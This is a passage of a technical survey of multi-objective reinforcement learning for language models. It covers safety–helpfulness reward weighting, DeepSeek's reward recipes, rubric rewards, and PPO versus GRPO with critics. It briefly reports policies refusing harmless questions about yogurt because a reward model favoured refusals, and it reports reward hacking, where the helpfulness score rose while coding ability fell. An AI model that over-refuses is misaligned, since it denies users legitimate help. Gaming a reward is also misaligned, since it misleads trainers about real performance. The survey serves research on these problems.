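Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on BeaverTails, a set of mostly harmful requests. They compared MAESTRO with rewarded soups, Bone Soups (which trains the models on mixed rewards before averaging them) and Panacea (which builds the reward weights into the network's layers and draws them from a fixed distribution). The results are for harmlessness and helpfulness. A larger hypervolume is better, and the last column gives each method's weighted reward at the reward weights where it performed worst.

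| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Worst weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

These gaps are several times the variation across five seeds, and MAESTRO also led on humour and helpfulness. It stayed ahead when Lee and colleagues rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness responses with reward models not used in training. On Reddit summaries, its hypervolume was about the same as Bone Soups' (1.48 against 1.47), and its worst weighted reward was lower. The two summary rewards barely conflict, so there was little trade-off to learn.

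MAESTRO's shared policy also matched or beat the eleven separately trained policies. In principle, a policy trained for one weighting should do at least as well at that weighting as a shared one, so the separate runs were probably not fully trained. The ability to follow weights also generalized across objectives. After training on one pair, the policy responded to weights for the other pair over a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's.

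### Who should set the weight on safety

Letting users adjust the weights also lets them give up safety. When asked which animals to hunt for fun, MAESTRO's policy gave a list at full weight on helpfulness, added advice about licences at equal weights, and refused at full weight on harmlessness. Anyone who can edit the prompt can set the harmlessness weight to 0%. Shi and colleagues' method also accepts negative weights, which would reward harm if applied to a safety objective. PRISM's negative branch adds a risk if a developer releases the model, because someone could run that branch alone to reproduce the failures it learned.

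A minimum weight on safety may not be enough to prevent unsafe answers. The four-answer example shows this, using PRISM's ideal formula with $\eta = 1$, no negative branch, and a reference policy that writes each answer a quarter of the time. The combined policy writes the toxic-gas answer 86% of the time with no weight on safety, 52% at equal weights, and 24% when safety has a weight of 0.8. Full weight on safety leaves it at 11%, because the KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference. A larger $\eta$ would reduce the last two figures, but a provider would have to measure the rate of unsafe answers at every setting it offers.

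More weight on safety can also make answers worse. On a second dataset, Lee and colleagues' policies refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt when harmlessness was weighted heavily, because the reward model used in training gave such refusals high scores. A user who lowered the weight to get an answer about yogurt would also weaken the protection against dangerous advice.

Gârbacea proposes personalising within limits, so that the model adapts its detail, formality and technical depth to the user but keeps the same safety constraints for everyone. This suits the drain question, because neither the user who asks for fuller instructions nor anyone else in the building has agreed to breathe toxic gas. A developer could do this by constraining safety and letting users adjust only the other objectives. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a constrained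 method, MOPO, but its minimum levels are adjustable too, so the provider would have to keep control of the safety minimum.

Some organisations have good reasons to change safety rules, such as a game studio that may need violent dialogue. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, train a model to follow written safety rules instead of a numerical weight. Their sample rules for a studio allow blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs, a distinction that no single weight can express. Only authorised people, such as the studio's safety experts, may submit rules, and the model's provider reviews and can change them. Ordinary users get a version with the approved rules in place and never have direct access to the adjustable model.

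## How published models combine rewards in training

Reports on released models describe four ways of training on several objectives. A trainer can add several rewards for the same response, send each prompt to the scorer that suits it, or train on different objectives in successive stages. Developers can also train a specialist model for each area and then distil the specialists into one model, which learns to imitate them. Only the practice of adding rewards always puts competing scores into the same advantage, but the others still involve a trade-off:

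| Practice | Combines scores in one advantage? | What sets the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Add rewards for one response | Yes | The weights and how much each reward varies |
| Give each kind of prompt its own scorer | Not between scorers | The number of prompts of each kind and the size of their advantages |
| Train in stages | Not between stages | The order and length of the stages |
| Distil specialists | Only while training each specialist | Which specialist the final model imitates on each prompt |

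DeepSeek has used all four, and its reports on R1, V3.2 and V4 are detailed enough to follow how its recipe changed.

### Which scores DeepSeek-R1 adds

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give formulas for R1's rewards in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so R1's training added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of the reasoning's words that are in the target language.

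R1's last stage of reinforcement learning also uses prompts that have no checkable answer. Guo and colleagues write the total reward for this stage as one long sum, but only some of its terms apply to any one prompt:

| Kind of prompt | Rewards added for each response |
|---|---|
| Maths, code, science or logic | Correctness + format + language consistency |
| General, from the helpfulness set | Helpfulness model's score + format + language consistency |
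| General, from the safety set | Safety model's score + format + language consistency |

The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, while the safety model also scores the reasoning. Guo and colleagues did not use reward models for reasoning problems because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training.

No response gets both a helpfulness score and a safety score, so R1's training doesn't require setting how much helpfulness one point of safety is worth. The reward for a response also can't reflect a conflict between the two. If the drain question were in the helpfulness set, and the four answers tied on format and language, GRPO would give the toxic-gas answer, A, the largest advantage, +1.34. In the safety set, A would get −1.73 and the three safe answers +0.58 each, however useful they were.

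The policy therefore has to learn the balance from different prompts, and the mix of prompts acts as a weight. The paper's supplement lists 66,000 questions for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness. If the trainer draws every question equally often, helpfulness shapes more than five times as many updates as harmlessness.

In the supplement, Guo and colleagues also test the effect of the language reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. With it, language consistency stayed stable and maths scores were about the same, but coding scores were slightly lower. They accepted the lower coding scores because people find the output easier to read.

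### Training in stages

R1's training alternated between imitating examples and reinforcement learning. The table shows four successive checkpoints. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use a GPT-4 model to judge answers to general requests.

| Training that produced the checkpoint | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 1,534 | 77.0 | 50.1 |
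| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 1,687 | 73.2 | 55.8 |
| Imitating about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1,746 | 75.6 | 62.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general prompts | 79.8 | 2,029 | 92.3 | 87.6 |

For the third row, DeepSeek went back to the base model rather than continuing from the second row, and trained it on new examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning examples that came mostly from the second checkpoint, so R1 was already partly a product of distillation.

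Training on reasoning alone raised the AIME score by 15 points, while the Arena-Hard score fell by 3.8. The last stage raised Arena-Hard by 16.7 points and AlpacaEval by 25.5 without lowering the maths or coding scores. The Arena-Hard gain may overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek built the helpfulness model's training data with Arena-Hard's judging prompt, although a different model did the judging.

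General prompts and preference rewards appeared only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. Guo and colleagues kept this part short because longer training on the helpfulness model's scores can lead to reward hacking. In one of their experiments, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The helpfulness model did not score those problems, but every update changes the same parameters, so the objectives can still interfere with one another even when each prompt has its own scorer.

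Training in stages can also change how much partial success counts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes how to train models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to plan trips that meet many requirements. For the first two epochs (passes over the training data), the reward is the sum of scores on the separate requirements. A coarser score replaces it for the next two epochs, and in the last epoch only a plan that succeeds as a whole earns a reward. The sum gives a weak policy something to learn from, and the final reward needs no weights for combining scores.

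### One mixed stage in DeepSeek-V3.2

Training in stages risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills while it learns later ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives this as a reason for combining reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage. Reasoning and agent prompts get a rule-based reward for the outcome, a length penalty and a language-consistency reward. For general prompts, a judge model scores each response against a list of criteria specific to the prompt.

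In V3.2, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, although DeepSeek still calls the method GRPO. The objective still divides by the length of each response, so V3.2 includes only one of the two changes in Dr. GRPO.

V3.2 does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, as R1 does, and this keeps a small lapse on a minor reward from counting as much as a wrong answer. Suppose sixteen responses are all correct and well formatted, but one has 95% of its words in the target language while the others have 100%. R1's formula gives that response an advantage of −3.87, and V3.2's gives it −0.05.

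DeepSeek risked the failure that Liu and colleagues saw in their GDPO experiments, where a model trained without the division never learned the required format. DeepSeek may have avoided it because V3.2 had already imitated specialist models before this stage.

V3.2's other changes to GRPO make training more stable without altering how rewards combine:

- The trainer corrects the estimate of the KL divergence, which was biased when the policy had changed since it wrote the responses.
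- It ignores a response with a negative advantage if the policy's probabilities have moved too far since then.
- It makes each token pass through the same parts of the network in training as it did in generation.
- It excludes the same unlikely tokens in training as in generation.

Excluding the same tokens also helped V3.2 keep to one language, so this change in sampling partly served the same purpose as the language reward. DeepSeek also found that the best KL penalty strength depends on the subject, and that training on maths sometimes works better without the penalty.

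Some of V3.2's agent tasks need no weights because every requirement is compulsory. In one example, a user wants a three-day trip with no repeated cities, hotels, restaurants or attractions, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the hotel. A program checks whether the plan meets all the conditions. Such a reward is useless if the policy never succeeds, so DeepSeek kept only the 4,417 tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

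*Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that converts images of documents into structured text. Its developers trained it on eight tasks, including reading tables, charts and chemical formulas, in one run of reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

### How a rubric becomes one reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, gives each criterion a weight and has a judge model score the response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each one. Another model often writes the rubrics. In *RankBuffer* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads a question and seven ranked answers to it, then writes three to five criteria with whole-number weights from 1 to 5. The criteria stay fixed throughout training.

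An invented rubric for the drain question shows the arithmetic. The reward is the weighted total divided by 12, the highest possible total. The last row gives the advantage under V3.2's rule.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends nothing that produces toxic gas | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives a method likely to clear the drain | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Explains the steps in order | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
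| Explains when to call a plumber | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Advantage | | −0.06 | +0.19 | +0.02 | −0.15 |

The trainer receives only one reward for each answer, but that reward is still a weighted sum. The unsafe answer, A, outscores D, which is safe but unhelpful, because A meets every other criterion. Safe answers are guaranteed to outscore unsafe ones only if the weight on safety exceeds 7, the total of the other weights. If weights are capped at 5, the rubric's author must make the other criteria count for less.

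Rubrics also cause a scaling problem when a batch mixes several kinds of prompt. The four advantages in the table average about 0.10 in size, while a maths problem that the policy solves half the time gives advantages of size 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation, as R1 did, would make the advantages for the two prompts similar in size. Under V3.2's rule, the maths problem has about five times the influence unless the developer rescales the rubric scores.

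Rewarding a narrow criterion can have side effects, as in the GRPO experiments on long factual answers in *From Refuse to Richness* (2026). When an 8-billion-parameter model was rewarded only for statements that the evidence supported, its responses became much shorter within a few steps, because writing less is the safest way to avoid unsupported statements. This reward improved factual support fastest, but the answers covered no more of the points in the rubric than before training. To counter this shortening, very short answers received a fixed penalty without being sent to the judge.

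The judge's errors also enter the advantage. *R3* (2025), which trains judges to work with many kinds of rubric, found that GRPO generally did worse than direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The paper attributes this to poorly calibrated scores, meaning their size doesn't reliably reflect quality, but it did not isolate the cause.

DeepSeek was already using model judges before R1. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that judged its own answers to open-ended questions by voting. When tested on choosing the better of two responses, it was right 87.0% of the time with one judgement and 89.6% with a majority vote of six.

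*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) takes self-judgement further by using the policy itself to score responses against rubrics. The paper reports that reinforcement learning improves the policy's judging along with its writing. This method replaces the separate reward models that DeepSeek used for R1 and needs few human labels. A likely weakness is that the same error in the policy may lead it to give a wrong answer and mark that answer as correct.

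### Specialists and distillation

Training for both V3.2 and V4 begins with specialist models. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate models with reinforcement learning in six areas, including maths, programming and search, as well as models for writing and general questions. It then trained the final model to imitate examples generated by the specialists. After this step, the final model was slightly worse than each specialist in its own area, and the mixed stage of reinforcement learning closed the gap.

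V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, drops the mixed stage. DeepSeek still trains each specialist with GRPO, but it then merges more than ten of them through on-policy distillation:

1. The final model, called the student, writes a response to a prompt.
2. A specialist, called the teacher, reads the same text and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. The trainer changes the student's probabilities to bring them closer to the teacher's.

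The student needs no reward, group or advantage. Shen and colleagues therefore place the original form of this method outside policy-gradient training, because it replaces the average reward with a measure of distance between two models. DeepSeek minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is teacher $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight.

A version that needs less compute uses only the token that the student drew, with $\log(\pi_i/\pi_\theta)$ as its advantage. If the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69. DeepSeek found this version noisy and often unstable, so V4's trainer compares the probabilities of all the tokens in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. Storing all those probabilities would take too much space, so DeepSeek saves the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recomputes the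 probabilities when needed. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that information about the tokens the student did not draw may matter more when there are many teachers.

The formula could bring the trade-off back. If the weights add up to 1 and every teacher applied to a given prompt, the best student for that prompt would be

$$\pi \propto \prod_i \pi_i^{\,w_i},$$

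the same kind of weighted product that PRISM builds from its branches. The teachers' weights would then do the work of reward weights. DeepSeek seems to avoid this by matching prompts to teachers, so that the student learns maths from the maths specialist and programming from the programming specialist.

Matching removes conflicts between areas but not within an area. An answer about a blocked drain must be both helpful and safe, so the specialist that teaches the student to answer it must already have learned to balance the two from its own rewards. Reasoning specialists likewise need one reward that covers both correctness and length. DeepSeek trains separate versions with different length penalties, and the final model offers three levels of reasoning effort, which let users choose between speed and thoroughness without setting reward weights.

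DeepSeek reports that distillation avoids the performance loss that often comes from mixed reinforcement learning or from averaging models' parameters. Its account of the method includes no direct comparison, so it is hard to tell how much V4 gained from the change.

### Separate normalisation and missing details

He et al. describe a weighted sum with fixed weights as the prevailing practice, and R1's formulas fit that description. Unlike GDPO, R1 and V3.2 do not normalise each reward separately. V4's specialists use GRPO with settings close to those of DeepSeek's earlier models, but it is unclear whether they divide by the standard deviation.

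Some more specialised systems use GDPO. *APE* (2026), which trains a model to improve prompts for generating and editing images, switches from GRPO to GDPO when a judge model scores several test points. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO with weighted rewards to train a search agent. Both use it because adding the rewards before normalising them hides differences between them.

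Separate normalisation is not always safer when the rewards are criteria in a rubric. If the trainer normalises the four criteria for the drain question separately and then applies the same weights, A's advantage before the batch step is +0.15, so training slightly reinforces the toxic-gas answer. Adding the criteria before normalising gives A a small negative advantage. The results differ because separate normalisation makes a high score count for more when few responses get it, and A is the only answer to get full marks for explaining the steps and for mentioning a plumber.

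Outsiders cannot repeat such calculations for DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek published the weights in R1's reward formulas but not the spread of the reward models' scores, so the influence of format and language on general prompts is unknown. For V3.2's mixed stage, it mentioned a length penalty and a language reward without giving their formulas or weights, and for V4 it gave no values for the teachers' weights. Experiments that change one part at a time are also rare. The language-reward experiment did this, but with a 7-billion-parameter model rather than the 671-billion-parameter R1.

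## Scale's comparison of GRPO with PPO, and the return of critics

DeepSeek's published recipes don't use a critic, but another Chinese company, Z.ai, went back to one for GLM-5.2, a model for long coding tasks released in June 2026. Other critic-based methods have also beaten GRPO on maths and coding, usually in tests at a single batch size. Wei and colleagues at Scale AI varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs and found that it largely determines which method does better.

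### What a trainer loses without a critic

Giving every token in a response the same advantage skips credit assignment, or working out which parts of the response led to the reward. The errors cancel out over many responses, because harmless steps in failed attempts also appear in successful ones, but training generally needs more responses when they are longer.

Wei and colleagues put a limit on how fast this noise grows. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate from a response of $H$ tokens is its reward times the sum of $H$ terms, one per token. Each term averages zero given the text before it, so the products of different terms also average zero. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, then

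$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|R\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big\|^2 \le \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big\|^2 \le CH,$$

where $C$ is the largest average squared length of any one term. If the noise does grow in proportion to $H$ and the true gradient stays the same size, responses ten times as long need a batch ten times as large for the same precision.

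GRPO also needs several responses per prompt. Sixteen short answers to a maths problem take little compute to generate, but each of sixteen attempts at a programming task may involve dozens of commands and need its own sandbox. When a model learns from real use, there is often only one response to each request.

### How lambda trades noise for bias

PPO's $\lambda$ setting balances the critic's errors against noise. When the only reward comes at the end, its weight in the advantage of a token $n$ places earlier is $\lambda^n$, and the critic's predictions supply the rest. At the common setting of 0.95, the weight is 0.006 a hundred tokens from the end, so for most of a long chain of reasoning the advantages depend almost entirely on the critic.

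Wei and colleagues made $\lambda$ depend on the response's length:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

The final reward's weight at the first token is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length. They tested $\alpha$ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, which gives weights of about 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51. A smaller $\alpha$ makes training rely more on the critic.

A larger batch reduces noise but not bias. Wei and colleagues describe each method by two numbers. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient estimate and the true gradient, so it is 1 when the two point the same way. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance per response divided by the squared length of the average estimate. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine is approximately

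$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$, while GRPO without the division by the standard deviation has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$. With 256 responses, the expected cosine is 0.36 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. With 16,384 responses, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.90 for GRPO. The two are equal at a batch size of about 4,300 responses.

### Results on control tasks

All runs used the same policy objective, so PPO and GRPO differed in how they computed advantages and sampled responses. PPO sampled one response per prompt and GRPO usually sampled sixteen, but Wei and colleagues matched the total number of responses in each batch.

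Most runs trained small networks on two simulated control tasks. In Pendulum the policy swings up a pole and balances it, and in HalfCheetah it makes a jointed figure run. The reward came only at the end, after 5, 25 or 200 actions. GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation here. The table gives the batch size from which GRPO stayed ahead or, if the two methods tied, the batch size from which PPO no longer led. A method leads if the gap between the two is more than twice the gap's standard error over five seeds.

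| Task | Actions | Against PPO, α = 0.1 | Against PPO, α = 0.5 | Against PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
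| HalfCheetah | 200 | Tie from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |

GRPO took longer to catch up with PPO on longer tasks and on the more complex of the two tasks. Including the language-model runs, GRPO finished ahead in six of seven comparisons with PPO at $\alpha = 0.1$. Against PPO at the two settings that relied less on the critic, it finished ahead in six of sixteen comparisons, tied in seven and trailed in three.

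To check the explanation, Wei and colleagues estimated the true gradient from about two million simulated attempts at each checkpoint. As attempts lengthened from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 on Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, PPO's gradient was always less aligned with the true gradient than GRPO's after the earliest updates. PPO was less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons, so in the other 24 the critic added bias without reducing noise.

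PPO with $\lambda = 1$ scored almost the same as PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ on both tasks, so most of the benefit of a lightly used critic on these tasks apparently came from giving each action its own baseline.

### Results on language models

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 maths problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. They also trained Qwen3.5-4B as a terminal agent, which types commands in a sandbox for up to 64 turns and then submits its work to hidden tests. GRPO divided by the standard deviation in both cases. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on five maths benchmarks for the first model and two terminal benchmarks for the second.

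| Task | Responses per batch | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Maths | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
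| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

On terminal tasks, PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points at a batch size of 512, but the lead had disappeared at 2,048. On maths, relying heavily on the critic helped PPO with small batches but left it behind GRPO with large ones.

The maths critic saw the reference solution and the terminal critic saw the grading tests, both of which were hidden from the policy. Few developers could give critics this kind of advantage in ordinary chat training. On maths, it mattered little to the trained policies. The critic with the solution explained 97% of the variance in rewards at the end of a response, compared with 53% for a critic without it, but the benchmark averages of the policies trained with each critic were within 0.3 points of each other. Hidden information may still account for some of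 PPO's lead on terminal tasks.

### When the critic pays for itself

At a batch size of 128, PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ matched GRPO at 512 on terminal tasks, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. These figures leave out pretraining the critic, which took about 50 GPU-hours and was reused across several runs. Even if all of the pretraining were counted toward a single run, PPO would still use less than half as many GPU-hours as GRPO. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

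PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ scored 38.8% on the terminal benchmarks at a batch size of 512, almost the same as GRPO's 38.9% at 2,048, so the comparison at 2,048 does not mean that GRPO always needs less compute to reach a high score. On held-out tasks from the training collection, however, the same GRPO run scored 70.8% and the PPO run only 62.3%. The better choice therefore depends on which test better represents the intended use.

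Generating responses took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in the terminal runs, and the estimates exclude the processors that run the sandboxes. A critic can reduce the number of attempts needed, so the case for using one would be stronger if sandboxes, tool calls or judge models were expensive.

The terminal results come from one training seed per setting, and their standard errors measure only the variation between repeated tests of the same trained model. Wei and colleagues also used one starting model for each kind of task and did not vary the critic's size. All runs of a given kind had the same number of updates, so larger batches also meant more training data. The batch sizes at which GRPO catches up with PPO may therefore differ for other models and longer runs.

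### GRPO in classical environments

An earlier study, *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025), found a stronger case for critics. On five standard control tasks, with ten seeds each, PPO with a critic clearly beat every critic-free method on all but CartPole, a short pole-balancing task. GRPO did about as well as subtracting the batch's average reward.

HalfCheetah was the hardest task for GRPO. Without a discount on later rewards, none of the critic-free methods learned it. A discount factor of 0.9, which gives rewards ten steps away about a third of their weight, worked best. The researchers suggest that HalfCheetah is harder because its episodes all run to the same length, while episodes on the other tasks can end early, which separates good attempts from bad ones even without a critic.

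These experiments put GRPO at a disadvantage in two ways. Episodes in the same group had different random starts, so some differences in reward came from the starting position rather than the policy's choices. This may also be why groups of eight did better than larger ones. GRPO's batches were small, usually eight episodes, and the Scale experiments suggest that a critic helps most when batches are small. Wei and colleagues compared attempts from the same start and still found PPO ahead on HalfCheetah at 200 actions, unless PPO relied heavily on its critic.

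### VAPO's repairs to PPO

Ordinary PPO can fail badly on long reasoning. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, used it to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, and the model scored only 5% on the 2024 AIME competition. The model stopped reasoning and wrote very short answers. Their improved version, VAPO (value-model-based augmented proximal policy optimisation), reached 60%, compared with 50% for DAPO and 47% for an earlier GRPO run on the same base model.

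Three of the changes concern the critic:

- The critic trains on responses from a fixed policy before the policy starts learning. Developers often start a critic from a reward model, but a reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to score unfinished ones too low. Without this preparation, VAPO scored 11%.
- The critic learns with $\lambda = 1$, so its targets are actual final rewards and not its own later predictions. The policy uses a smaller $\lambda$. Without this separation, VAPO scored 33%.
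- The policy's $\lambda$ depends on response length, through the formula that Wei and colleagues later adopted. With a fixed $\lambda$, VAPO scored 45%.

VAPO sets $\alpha$ to 0.05, so it still relies heavily on the critic. For a response of 10,000 tokens, $\lambda$ is 0.998. The reward then keeps more than a third of its weight about 500 tokens from the end, compared with about 20 tokens from the end when $\lambda = 0.95$. It still has almost no direct influence on the first half of the response. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) lists the critic's accuracy as a possible weakness and calls for adaptive rules with a better theoretical basis.

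The critic probably accounts for only part of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO. VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers, and removing this extra loss lowered its score from 60% to 54%. Sampling sixteen responses for each of 512 prompts scored 60%, while sampling one for each of 8,192 prompts scored 55%. Sampling several responses to the same prompt can therefore help even when the trainer has a critic and does not need to compare them.

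### SAO and one response per prompt

Agent attempts vary greatly in length, so a trainer that waits for a whole batch leaves many GPUs idle. Asynchronous training avoids this by using attempts as they finish. GRPO is poorly suited to asynchronous training because a finished attempt must wait for the slowest attempt in its group, and the policy keeps changing in the meantime.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one attempt per prompt and a critic. Its method, SAO, updates the critic twice for each policy update and freezes the critic's attention layers, whose gradients were unstable. SAO also starts with a critic pretrained on a large amount of data. To limit the effect of outdated attempts, it ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated it.

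An agent's transcript mixes its own commands with output from tools, which the policy did not write. SAO calculates advantages over the agent's tokens only. For the last token of one action, $a_i$, the change in prediction is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{first token of } a_{i+1}) - V(\text{last token of } a_i).$$

If a command breaks the program and the next output is an error message, the critic's prediction drops after that message, which lowers the command's advantage. Giving each turn a single advantage instead of one per token lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 89.8% to 87.3% after 400 steps.

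On four maths benchmarks, SAO scored 3.8 to 4.3 points higher than GRPO when both trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and used the same rule for ignoring tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can fix real software bugs, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO 27.0%. All these runs used batches of 128, a size at which Wei and colleagues also found critics useful.

The result depends on careful critic training. With one critic update per step, SAO fell to 69.8% on BeyondAIME, a set of difficult maths problems, below GRPO's 70.8%. With the attention layers unfrozen, it fell to 90.6% on AIME, below GRPO's 93.5%. A critic alone did not keep training stable. VAPO without SAO's rule for ignoring tokens collapsed after about 90 steps, while ordinary GRPO lasted about 160.

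*Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced SAO without its pretrained critic, which is not public. In that setup, GRPO did better on single-turn reasoning, while SAO still did better on agent tasks. Li²SAO therefore starts with group comparisons and switches to single responses once the critic has learned enough. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) adopts SAO because repeated agent sessions are resource-intensive, but describes this choice as an engineering trade-off, not as evidence that SAO is generally better than GRPO.

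### Why Z.ai returned to a critic

Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2, according to Hou and colleagues, two of whom worked on SAO as interns there. DeepLearning.AI's article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* says that Z.ai trained earlier GLM models with GRPO but changed methods because GLM-5.2's tasks were so long that it split individual attempts into pieces, which it could not easily average. A critic let it judge each attempt separately.

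The pieces probably come from compaction, in which an agent replaces a long history with a summary and continues. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists SAO with compaction among the techniques of GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3. One attempt might have three pieces and another seven, with no natural way to match them. A trainer could still compare the final rewards of whole attempts, but then every piece of an attempt would get the same advantage, even a summary that lost something important.

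Z.ai's announcement, *GLM-5.2* (2026), reports 81.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 63.5% for GLM-5.1, and 62.1% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 58.4%. These gains do not isolate the critic's effect, because GLM-5.2 also had a new architecture and much more training on long contexts. The gain of 2.8 points on SWE-bench Verified in Hou and colleagues' smaller experiment is more direct evidence of that effect.

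### What a critic could do with several rewards

A critic can predict each reward separately, which can show how each part of a response affected each reward. Suppose we run a critic on answer A, the drain advice that produces toxic gas. Before the answer begins, the critic predicts the average rewards of the four answers, 5 for helpfulness and 0.75 for safety. The advantages below are the changes in its predictions, as with $\lambda = 0$.

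| Part of answer A | Predicted helpfulness afterwards | Predicted safety afterwards | Helpfulness advantage | Safety advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing standing water | 6.5 | 0.75 | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Mixing the two products | 7.5 | 0 | +1.0 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| When to call a plumber | 8 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

The sums add up to +2.25, the advantage that GRPO without the division gives every token in A. With a critic, the safety penalty falls only on the dangerous advice. That advice still gets a positive advantage at equal weights, because it also makes the answer more helpful, but a safety weight above 1.33 makes its advantage negative. Without a critic, the safety weight must exceed 4 to make the advantage negative, and training then also discourages the harmless parts of the answer.

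But the critic's safety prediction must fall at the right moment. If it fell only after the advice about plumbers, that advice would get −0.25 and the dangerous mixture +1. With $\lambda = 1$, this late critic would instead give all three parts the same −0.75 for safety, which avoids singling out the wrong part but does not locate the error. Rare failures make such mistakes more likely. If 95% of answers are safe, a critic that always predicts 0.95 has an average squared error of only 0.0475, yet it cannot locate any unsafe advice.

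Separate predictions for each reward are not always necessary. Generalised advantage estimation is linear, so with accurate critics, the weighted sum of the advantages for separate rewards equals the advantage from one critic trained on the weighted sum of the rewards. Separate predictions matter when the trainer combines advantages in another way, as PAPO does with its two-headed critic, or changes the weights during training. For example, if the penalty on unsafe answers rose during training, the predictions of a critic trained on the combined reward would become out of date.

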